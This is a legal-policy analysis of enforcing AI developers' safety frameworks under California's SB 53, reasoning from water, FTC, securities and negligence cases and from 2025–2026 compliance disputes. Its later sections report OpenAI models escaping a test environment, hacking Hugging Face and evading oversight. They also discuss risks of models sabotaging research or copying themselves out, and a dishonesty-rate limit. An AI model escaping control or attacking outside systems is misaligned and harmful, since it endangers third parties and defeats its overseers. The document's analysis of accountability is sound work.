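All three courts used the *Chevron* test, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). That decision weakens the Seventh Circuit's reasoning more than the others', because the Seventh Circuit deferred to the EPA while the Ninth and Second mostly found the statute clear. But the three rulings remain precedents, because the Supreme Court declined to reopen cases decided under the old test.

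AI frameworks in California are less secret than the farm plans were, because SB 53 requires developers to publish them. But a published framework can refer to private limits. OpenAI, for example, promises to compare test scores with levels set in advance. Unless it discloses those levels, a reader will know that limits exist but not what they are, much like the farm's neighbour.

The water cases would not require California to review frameworks, even by analogy. The courts required review because Congress had set a standard that each plan had to meet, whereas SB 53 does not set a level of safety. The comparison is closer in the European Union, where the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they commit to in their frameworks. It would also become closer in California if the state adopted the baseline standards that the Governor proposed in November. If the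 state then presumed that any developer following its own framework met the baseline, critics could raise almost the same objection as Browning.

### San Francisco and duties defined by results

San Francisco's wastewater permit runs to 300 pages, and the city considered it a detailed list of required steps, according to The Washington Times (2025). But it also made the city responsible for the quality of the water it discharged into. Weil's *Supreme Court Strikes Down End-Result Requirements in Clean Water Act Permits* (2025) explains that a permit holder could face large penalties under such terms even if its own discharge had not caused the drop in quality.

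In March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the EPA could not impose these terms. Justice Alito's majority opinion relied on the word "limitation" in the Clean Water Act. According to a Federalist Society summary, he read it as a restriction imposed from outside, so the EPA had to specify what the city must do rather than leave the city to work it out. In 1972 Congress had also abandoned a system that penalised polluters after water quality fell. The Act now protects dischargers that comply with their permits, and that protection would mean little if they could follow every instruction and still be liable.

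The EPA can still set requirements without numbers. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) distinguishes limits on particular pollutants, instructions such as using "best practices", and penalties tied to water quality. The Court rejected only the last of these.

Justice Barrett, in the main dissent, argued that a restriction can still be a limitation when the permit holder has to find its own way to comply. Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* quotes her describing the arrangement as one in which the city formulates the plan. She also warned that without such restrictions the EPA might find it harder to issue the permits that towns and businesses need. A Bloomberg Law commentary, *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits*, adds that the agency may be unable to draft specific enough conditions for every permit.

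The decision interprets one provision of one statute, so it does not stop California from enforcing a result that a developer has promised. OpenAI made such a promise, in words it chose itself, when it committed to "sufficiently minimize" a model's risk. But the practical difficulty in San Francisco's case, where several dischargers can pollute the same bay, could also arise with AI, because an attacker can use several companies' models. If a hacker used one model to find a weakness and another to exploit it, a court would struggle to decide which developer had failed to keep its risk low enough.

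Coglianese and Crum note that AI can also be hard to judge by results. The performance test for ordinary brakes works for a car's AI-assisted brakes too, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that a comparable test is much harder to design.

### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a laboratory that tested patients' samples for cancer. In 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. Between July 2007 and May 2008, the program exposed a file containing the personal information of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that LabMD's data security was so poor that it was an unfair business practice, and ordered the company to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

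In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the FTC's order against LabMD because it did not identify anything in particular that the company had to stop doing. Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, so the decision did not clear the company. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates Cease and Desist Order as Unenforceable*, the court found that the order held LabMD to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

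The difficulty would have become obvious when the FTC tried to enforce the order. A court needs clear and convincing evidence that a company has violated such an order (Washington Legal Foundation, 2018). Suppose an FTC expert testified that a reasonable programme would scan every computer weekly, and LabMD's expert said monthly scans were enough. The order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them, and LabMD could not have known beforehand how often it had to scan to comply.

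Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have issued a narrower, easily enforced order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. LabMD already had a policy against installing them, and its failure to make that policy effective was the most concrete part of the case against it.

A promise of "reasonable safeguards" in a safety framework would probably cause similar arguments between experts. The analogy is limited, though, because the FTC wrote LabMD's order, whereas an AI developer chooses its own wording. An attorney general who sues for a civil penalty also normally has to prove only that a violation is more likely than not, a lower standard than clear and convincing evidence.

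The case may matter most if an attorney general and a developer settle a dispute. If a settlement required Larch to "comply with its framework," the court's order would include every vague clause in the framework. An order to complete ten working days of testing on the release version and file the log within a week would be much easier to enforce.

### Reading a clause as a process or a result

Some promises of results are easier to enforce than the San Francisco ruling might suggest, because the company can check the result in advance. It can check a test score before it releases a model, but it cannot check the likelihood of a catastrophe in the same way. The following clauses from earlier sections show the difference.

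| Wording | What the developer promises | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| "Holistic judgment" of the evidence | A careful process | Records showing that nobody examined important evidence |
| Ten working days of testing | A specific step | A log that stops on the sixth day |
| A dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 | A measured result | A score above the limit |
| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | A result in the world | Expert evidence that too much risk remained |

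A reviewer should identify the kind of promise before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, the reviewer may treat a bad conclusion as proof of a bad process, as the pipeline regulator did, or accept extensive meeting notes as proof that a developer met a numerical limit. Some clauses require two separate findings. For example, if a framework requires a committee to consider the test results and then keep the risk acceptably low, the committee could do the first and fail at the second.

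### Who decides what an unclear clause means

In the pipeline case, the regulator asked the court to accept its reading of its own rule. Courts at the time generally deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of its own ambiguous regulation, and Graves would have deferred here. The majority did not defer because it found the rule clear and because ExxonMobil had lacked notice. The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of deference in 2019.

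Under SB 53, the attorney general enforces a framework that the developer wrote, and so cannot claim to know what the developer meant. The act does not require courts to defer to the attorney general's interpretation. A developer might therefore ask the court to defer to its own reading, because it wrote the framework and has the technical knowledge. OpenAI has already used a system card to explain what it meant by a disputed clause.

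Agencies made roughly the same argument for deference. Justice Antonin Scalia and other critics objected that an agency that can interpret its own rules has a reason to write them vaguely and settle their meaning later. The objection is stronger for a company, which may profit directly from the looser reading. A developer's explanation is useful evidence of what a technical term means, especially if it predates the dispute, but a court should still decide for itself what the clause requires.

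### Does a vague framework protect its author?

The government wrote most of the text at issue in these cases, including the duty to "consider" risks and the order against LabMD. Fair notice normally protects people from unclear rules that someone else imposed on them, but under SB 53 the company facing the penalty chose the wording of its own framework.

Suppose Larch's framework promises ten days of testing on "the model" before release. Staff spend ten days testing a nearly finished version, engineers then make small improvements, and Larch releases the result. The attorney general sues, arguing that "the model" meant the version Larch released. Larch replies that the phrase meant the model in general, including late drafts.

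Larch's best argument is that a penalty is still a punishment by the state, whoever wrote the framework. According to a passage that Elrod quotes, a rule backed by penalties must give people notice of what it requires and limit "the discretion of the enforcing authority". Larch may not need notice of what its own framework says, but if the attorney general can choose between two plausible readings after the event, he or she could apply the strict one to a company he or she dislikes and the loose one to a company he or she favours. Although Larch knew what it meant by "the model", it could not know how the attorney general would later interpret the phrase. California also chose to give company documents legal force without reviewing them first, and it could have asked Larch to clarify the clause when it was published.

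The attorney general's best argument is that Larch could have prevented the dispute by adding the word "final". ExxonMobil had to make sense of a contradictory report that other people had written, whereas Larch only had to ask its own staff what they meant. Courts often interpret unclear wording in a contract against the party that wrote it, and California's Civil Code applies this rule when other methods of interpretation leave a contract uncertain. If vague wording protected the developer that wrote it, the vaguest framework would give the most protection, and a developer could decide for itself whether it had complied, which Graves thought no regulator could have intended.

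The contract rule fits imperfectly, because a framework is not a contract with the public and courts tend to read unclear penal laws in favour of the person facing punishment. The rule also helps only if a clause has two possible meanings. Sorrel's promise to test "as appropriate" is vague, but it plainly leaves the amount of testing to Sorrel, so reading it against Sorrel would not require ten days of testing instead of one. The attorney general could only argue, as in the pipeline case, that Sorrel had not used its discretion carefully and in good faith.

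The fairest guide to a clause's meaning is probably how the company read it before the dispute. If Larch's instructions told staff to test the final version, Larch could hardly claim to be surprised when the attorney general read the framework the same way. If Larch had openly tested late drafts for years and said so in its system cards, a sudden penalty would be much harder to justify. The attorney general could still announce the stricter reading for future releases.

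If there is no evidence of an earlier reading, a court would probably favour Larch, because the attorney general has to prove the violation. An independent reviewer who imposes no penalty could still report that Larch broke its promise as most readers would have understood it, and also explain the other reading.

A legislature could settle much of this in advance by requiring courts to read an ambiguous framework as a reasonable member of the public would. Developers would then know before publishing that they bear the risk of unclear wording, which answers most of the objection about notice. Some would switch to wording that openly gives them discretion, like Sorrel's, so the rule would work best alongside a requirement for detail, such as New York's.

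## Liability for what a developer says about its safety practices

A developer can be sued over its safety framework even where no law requires it to follow the framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and OpenAI chose a document other than its Preparedness Framework for SB 53. But both companies published these policies for outsiders to read. Investors, customers and injured people can sue under older, more general laws if a company misled them or was careless, and shareholders can sue directors who ignored a serious risk.

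| Type of case | Who can sue | What they must show | How a framework might help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A misleading statement that mattered to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | It records what the company told the market |
| Consumer deception | The FTC, state attorneys general, some customers | A statement likely to mislead people about something that matters to them | It records what the company told the public |
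| Negligence | People harmed | Unreasonable conduct that caused the harm | It lists precautions the company had thought of |
| Directors' oversight | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | A bad-faith failure to monitor the company | It names the risks the board should have watched |

### Factual claims and puffery

American securities law bans materially misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares and other securities. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts treat puffery as immaterial. Puffery is language too vague or promotional for anyone to rely on as fact, such as a claim to be deeply committed to safety.

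These rules matter more as AI developers prepare to sell shares to the public. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four nonprofits, cites an amended registration statement that Anthropic filed with the SEC on 10 November 2026. If the sale goes ahead, investors could sue Anthropic over a misleading registration statement without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. They would normally have to prove that the company knew a claim was misleading, or was reckless about it, if the claim appeared only in a framework on its website.

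*Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014, reproduced by FindLaw) is the most useful precedent. JinkoSolar, a solar panel maker, sold shares in New York in May 2010. Its prospectus described the pollution equipment at its Chinese factories and the environmental teams on duty there 24 hours a day. Less than four weeks after the sale, the company told Chinese regulators that one plant was not disposing of hazardous waste properly and was emitting high levels of fluorides. The following year, fish died in large numbers in a nearby river, residents rioted, and the government ordered the plant to close.

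A trial judge dismissed the investors' suit, but the Second Circuit revived it. Every sentence in the prospectus may have been literally true, since JinkoSolar did have the equipment and the teams. But the description reassured investors that reasonably effective measures were in place, which would be misleading if those measures were failing to prevent substantial violations at the time. Judge Winter compared it to a prospectus that mentions a fire risk and a new sprinkler system but not that the sprinklers don't work. A general warning that pollution fines could be costly did not make up for the omission. The court decided only that the case could proceed, not whether JinkoSolar had misled anyone.

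Investors lost in the Second Circuit's *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019). The agency that runs Medicare had sent Cigna, a health insurer, more than 75 notices of rule violations and then barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Cigna had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules and expected to keep spending "significant resources" on compliance. Judge Cabranes held that no reasonable investor would take these remarks as assurances that Cigna was complying, because they were generic and Cigna had surrounded them with warnings that the rules were complex and changeable. He called the statements about integrity in Cigna's ethics code "a textbook example of 'puffery'", and contrasted Cigna's statements with the "confident detail" in JinkoSolar's prospectus.

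The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result in 2017 in a case against Hewlett-Packard. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's ethics code, partly through inaccurate expense reports that concealed his relationship with a contractor. Shareholders argued that Hewlett-Packard had misled them by publishing the code and promoting its ethical standards. The court disagreed, reasoning that such a code sets out how staff should behave and does not imply that they always do. It added that companies are effectively obliged to have a code, so they should not face a fraud claim whenever someone breaks it.

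An AI developer could make the same argument about its framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. The argument is weaker for a framework than for an ethics code because SB 53 also requires the developer to follow it, and because frameworks mostly describe tests and approvals, which are easier to check than integrity.

Ethics codes are not always safe from investors' suits either. The jewellery company Signet argued that *Singh* barred a suit over what its codes said about protection from harassment. A New York judge ruled that *Singh* had not created an automatic rule for codes of conduct, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*. Signet later settled for $240 million, according to Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen.

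### The SolarWinds security statement

*SEC v. SolarWinds* is closer to a dispute about an AI framework because it concerned how a company described its technical safeguards on its website. SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had compromised one of its products, which they used to reach its customers. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in 2023.

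In July 2024 Judge Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He let proceed only the claims that the "Security Statement" on the company's website was materially false, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). He focused on the statement's descriptions of strong passwords and limits on employees' access to systems. The SEC had quoted internal messages and presentations suggesting that staff knew the company's practice was much worse. Engelmayer dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered what SolarWinds said in them about its commitment to security to be puffery.

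SolarWinds wrote the statement mainly for customers, but that did not protect the company, because investors could read the website too. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that it wrote its framework only for regulators and researchers.

No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. In July 2025 the two sides told the judge they had settled in principle, but the settlement fell through. In November the SEC permanently dropped the case, and the only settlement condition was a waiver of claims against the government, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The SEC wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the decision was an exercise of its discretion and does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Investors can still use the 2024 ruling in their own suits, but it shows only that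 such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss.

### Three sentences from real frameworks

OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it compares a model's test scores with levels it has "pre-determined". This is a factual claim about what OpenAI does, much like JinkoSolar's claim to have teams on duty. If staff chose the levels after seeing the scores, the claim would be false, and dated test files could prove that.

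Google DeepMind states in its framework that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities for governance. A court could treat this statement like Cigna's "policies and procedures", because it does not identify the people responsible or describe what they do. Investors would have a better case if they could show that nobody had any assigned responsibility.

OpenAI's commitment to deploy a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk is harder to classify. An announcement that a model's safeguards met this standard would be an opinion, since people can honestly disagree about how much risk is too much. The Supreme Court ruled in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare that an opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. The announcement could therefore be misleading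 if OpenAI did not mention that its own safety staff had concluded the safeguards were inadequate.

A promise about the future is not false when made just because the developer later breaks it. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, writes "we will test safeguards for ten working days" and means it, but a year later its testers stop after six days. Investors would have a stronger claim if Larch never intended to keep the promise. They would also have a stronger claim if Larch left the sentence on its website after six-day tests had become routine, because readers would reasonably take it as a description of current practice.

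Investors would also have to show that the four missing days mattered to the value of their shares. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is trivial for a company worth many billions. JinkoSolar's pollution was material partly because regulators could close its factories. An AI developer's investors would similarly need to link the lapse to a major event, such as the withdrawal of an important model or a serious accident.

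### Broken promises to customers and the public

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices in most industries. Under its long-standing policy, it must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The agency normally presumes that an express claim about a product is material. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

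The FTC has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception, and its reasoning would fit safety promises well. The drug company Eli Lilly promised to protect the privacy of people who subscribed to its email reminder service for Prozac users. In 2001 an employee accidentally displayed every subscriber's email address in a message to all 669 of them. The FTC still charged Eli Lilly with deception, because the promise implied that the company had taken suitable steps to keep the information private, and it had not properly trained or supervised its staff. Eli Lilly settled, so no court tested the theory.

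By the same reasoning, Larch's promise of ten days of testing would imply that it had enough testers and a schedule that allowed them ten days. If it never had either, the FTC could argue that the promise was deceptive from the start. The FTC would have a weaker case if an otherwise well-run testing team lapsed once.

The FTC could have trouble showing materiality here too, because few chatbot users have read the developer's framework. But the agency's test depends on the claim's audience, and a hospital or bank choosing between models might read the framework and ask about it. The FTC would have an easier case if Larch had advertised its testing to such customers.

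When a company is first caught in a deception, the FTC usually obtains an order governing its future conduct. If the company violates that order, the agency can seek large penalties, as it did with Facebook. The agency would also have to make the order specific enough for a court to enforce, since LabMD successfully challenged a vague security order.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can often seek penalties straight away. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Unlike SB 53's ban on false statements, it is not limited to catastrophic risk. To prove deception, the attorney general has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that anyone actually was. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but one misleading campaign can produce thousands of violations. In 2022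 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

A private plaintiff under the same law must have lost money or property because of the practice. A plaintiff who complains of a false statement generally also has to show that they relied on it. A company that paid extra for Larch's model because of the promised testing might qualify, but a worried citizen would not. A successful plaintiff can get only an injunction or their money back, not damages.

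The ban on "unlawful" practices could nevertheless let private plaintiffs enforce SB 53. California courts let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge violations of many other statutes, including some that don't themselves allow private suits. SB 53 reserves its penalty for the attorney general but doesn't expressly bar anyone else from seeking an injunction. A customer who lost money might therefore ask a court to order Larch to follow its framework. Larch would reply that lawmakers meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

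### A company's own rules in negligence cases

A person injured by an AI model could sue its developer for negligence even if they had never read the framework or relied on it. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable company would have, and that this failure caused their injury. Evidence that the developer broke its framework is relevant mainly to whether it acted reasonably.

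American courts usually let jurors hear that a company broke its own rules but do not let those rules define reasonable care. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002) explains why. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in a Wal-Mart's outdoor garden area. The store's manual told employees to clean up spills immediately and never leave them unattended, although witnesses disagreed about whether the manual applied outdoors. The trial judge told jurors that a breach of the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart recognized as ordinary care. The jurors put Wright's losses at $600,000 but found her 30 per cent at fault, which reduced her award to $420,000.

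The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Boehm reasoned that a company can choose rules stricter than ordinary care, for instance to attract customers with a tidy shop. He also reasoned that the instruction directed jurors to Wal-Mart's opinion of what was reasonable, but the law applies an objective standard. He noted that this standard can also count against a company, because one that believes it is being careful enough is still negligent if its conduct falls short.

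Larch faces greater liability under SB 53 than Sorrel, the invented developer that tested for one day after promising only to test "as appropriate". In a negligence case, jurors would instead decide how long a reasonable developer would have tested. If they settled on five days, Larch would have been careful enough and Sorrel would not, regardless of what either company had written.

Nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary standards, such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, can already influence how courts decide this. Other developers' frameworks could also serve as evidence of normal practice. But a court can find that an industry's normal practice falls short of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a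 tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

Causation may be the harder part of the case. If a criminal used Larch's model in a cyberattack, the victim would have to show that four more days of testing would probably have exposed the weakness, and that Larch would then have fixed it. Larch could also argue that the criminal was responsible, although courts sometimes hold a company liable for failing to guard against a crime it could foresee. Larch would find it difficult to claim that the attack was unforeseeable if its own framework listed such attacks among the catastrophic risks.

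Under SB 53, a developer's violation of its own framework might be stronger evidence of negligence in California than a store's violation of its own manual was in Indiana. California law presumes that a person was negligent if they violated a statute, the violation caused an injury of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. Because violating a framework also violates SB 53, a victim could argue that the presumption applies. Larch would answer that the act is mainly about transparency and that the state never approved Larch's ten-day rule as a measure of reasonable care. No court is known to have decided this question.

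### Does liability discourage strict rules?

SB 53 and the investor cases each give companies a reason to make vague promises. Cigna won because its statements were generic, while JinkoSolar had to keep defending itself because its prospectus was detailed. A cautious lawyer might also tell staff to write less down. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would turn honest internal risk assessments into weapons, and so discourage security officers from documenting weaknesses.

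JinkoSolar got into trouble, however, because it described its equipment in detail without saying that the equipment was failing to stop serious pollution. It could have given the same detail and avoided this claim by disclosing the failure. Larch can likewise publish a strict rule and disclose when it departs from it. Larch would be embarrassed and might lose customers, but an investor would find it much harder to claim that Larch had misled them.

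Negligence law does more to protect companies with ambitious rules. Boehm defended the Indiana approach because it "encourages following the best practices without necessarily establishing them as a legal norm". New York's highest court went further, holding that a breach of rules stricter than reasonable care is not evidence of negligence. That gives companies more freedom to experiment, but it could keep jurors from learning that a developer had identified a precaution and skipped it. Indiana's approach seems better suited to AI, because nobody has settled what reasonable care requires and jurors need evidence of what developers knew they could do.

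Kierans and colleagues argue that responsible developers would gain from documenting more, because good records help them show that they took care. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough governance records could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. The finding is encouraging, but nuclear operators work under detailed regulation that makes careful conduct easier to recognise. Documenting more also offers little to a developer whose records would show that it wasn't careful, and that developer has the most to gain from not keeping records.

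### Directors' duty of oversight

Shareholders can also sue directors, on the company's behalf, for failing to oversee it. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith. A board may have done so if it made no real effort to monitor a central risk, but a poor decision alone is not enough.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream company whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and found no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety, even though managers had received several reports of contamination. Blue Bell replied that it had followed government food-safety rules. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because following those rules did not show that the board itself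 had any system for monitoring safety.

A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it before the crashes. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

An AI developer's board would struggle to argue that catastrophic risk is a side issue, because the company's own framework treats it as central. If the framework required the board to approve certain risk reports, minutes that record no such approval would be strong evidence for shareholders. Minutes have become more important since Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights in 2025, usually limiting them to formal board papers and excluding directors' emails. Minutes can also protect directors if they show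 that the board received bad news, asked questions and followed up.

### Suits against AI developers

No court appears to have decided whether a developer that broke its safety framework deceived anyone or acted negligently. Two suits from November 2026 come close to raising the question, but neither depends mainly on a published framework.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its AI agents had escaped. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies".

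Bonta's stated grounds are the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53, whose enforcement rules reportedly did not cover the incident. If he can prove what he alleges about monitoring, the deception claim looks fairly strong, because constant oversight is a specific practice that can be checked against logs. For the claim about internal policies, he would also have to show that OpenAI had said or implied that it followed them, because breaking a private policy doesn't otherwise deceive the public. The nuisance claim doesn't require deception, but Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares.

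Four days earlier, the nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models and argue that practices such as letting AI systems improve themselves are unlawful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no defendant had responded and no court had ruled by 13 November.

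The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own statements about danger. They quote executives' predictions of disaster and a passage in Anthropic's registration statement warning that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements help prove that the companies knew of the risk, but they are a poor basis for a deception claim, since the nonprofits argue that the warnings are true. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff and resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, though money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

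## Disputes over compliance in 2025 and 2026

Most disputes over whether a developer followed its safety framework have taken place in public rather than in court. An outsider compares the company's published documents and makes an accusation, and the company answers through a spokesperson or a system card. The most frequent accuser is the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describes several of its complaints. The group wants stricter rules, but it usually quotes the clauses it relies on, so readers can check its reasoning.

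| Dispute | Question | What settled it or left it open |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Did a coding model exceed a limit on dishonesty? | The published score settled it, unless the limit was optional |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Did a "High" cyber rating alone require misalignment safeguards? | Open, because of the wording and the lack of a standard for autonomy |
| Google, February 2026 | Did an updated product need new safety evaluations? | Open, because outsiders could not see which model Google had tested |
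| OpenAI, July 2026 | Had two models reached the "Critical" threshold? | Open, because of the wording and the lack of a published finding |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Did OpenAI have to publish risk tiers? | The wording doesn't promise it, but a related question about loss of control is open |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of going ahead without those safeguards, violating both the framework and SB 53.

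OpenAI had already published its answer in the model's system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability was enough to require the safeguards. It said its "intended meaning" was that they are needed only when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The published requirement had two conditions, High cyber capability and large-scale internal use, and OpenAI added a third in the system card. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

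The third condition is sensible as policy, because a model that can break into computers but loses track of long tasks would struggle to sabotage a company's research or copy itself to outside servers. But that does not show that the published text includes the condition. Nolan reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The critics' reading fits the published wording better, and OpenAI conceded that readers could take it that way.

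Early drafts or staff instructions from before February could show that OpenAI had always intended the third condition. The date of the clarification also matters, because the requirement concerns internal use, which usually begins before a release. OpenAI wrote that it had started monitoring "internally deployed models such as GPT-5.3-Codex" five months earlier, but it did not say when large-scale use of this model began. If it began in January, OpenAI was relying on a condition it had not yet disclosed outside the company.

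If the requirement applied, OpenAI's monitoring probably did not satisfy it. The monitoring covered internal use of OpenAI's coding models but checked their activity only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring therefore did not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguard against internal risks would.

OpenAI interpreted the requirement as applying only if the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not demonstrated this ability, citing substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, and the results it published there were mixed.

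| Test | Result | What it suggests about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks | The model passed 80 per cent, and its predecessor 53 per cent | More; OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" |
| Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis | More |
| Multi-stage cyber scenarios set by Irregular, a security firm | The model solved none | Less |
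| Twenty research problems that had each delayed an OpenAI project | The model did slightly worse than its predecessor | Less, though the test mainly measures diagnosis |

The Midas Project added that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best available model can still fall short of a threshold. But OpenAI had not set a threshold, so neither side could show that the model was above or below one.

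OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It had no definitive proof that the model had High cyber capability, but assumed that it did because it could not rule this out. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, yet it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary because it had no evidence that the model had this ability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. OpenAI could reply that it had expert judgment to rely on and had never promised to assume the worst about every ability it could not measure.

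Both sides based their arguments on the same framework, and the system card gave outsiders more evidence than they usually have. But outsiders lacked a clear clause, a standard for autonomy and a record of how OpenAI had interpreted the clause before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office has not announced a finding since.

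### The "Critical" threshold after the July incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Within days, critics argued that the models had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had committed to halt development at that threshold.

A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

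Calvin told Fortune that one of the models, which OpenAI had not released, looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion, partly because the models had operated independently over a weekend. But he also identified the best argument against it, which is that the phrase "all severity levels" might require a model to exploit the most serious kinds of flaw. Nolan reports that it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified.

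That objection applies only to the first way of reaching the threshold. To assess the second, a reviewer would have to decide whether the models' strategy was new, whether Hugging Face was well defended, and whether the models' test instructions amounted to a general goal. Experts could still disagree about all three after reading the complete logs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

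OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had met the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. This was a reasonable response in the first week, when OpenAI may not have known enough to classify the models. But the commitment to halt has no deadline for deciding whether a model has reached the threshold, so a developer could keep training the model during the review.

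The commitment also requires less than some critics assumed. OpenAI promised to halt until "we have specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". This requires OpenAI only to specify the standards, whereas Calvin asked whether it would have the safeguards themselves before going further. A reviewer would therefore need to know when OpenAI concluded that a model was Critical, when it finished writing the standards, and when, if at all, it trained the model in between.

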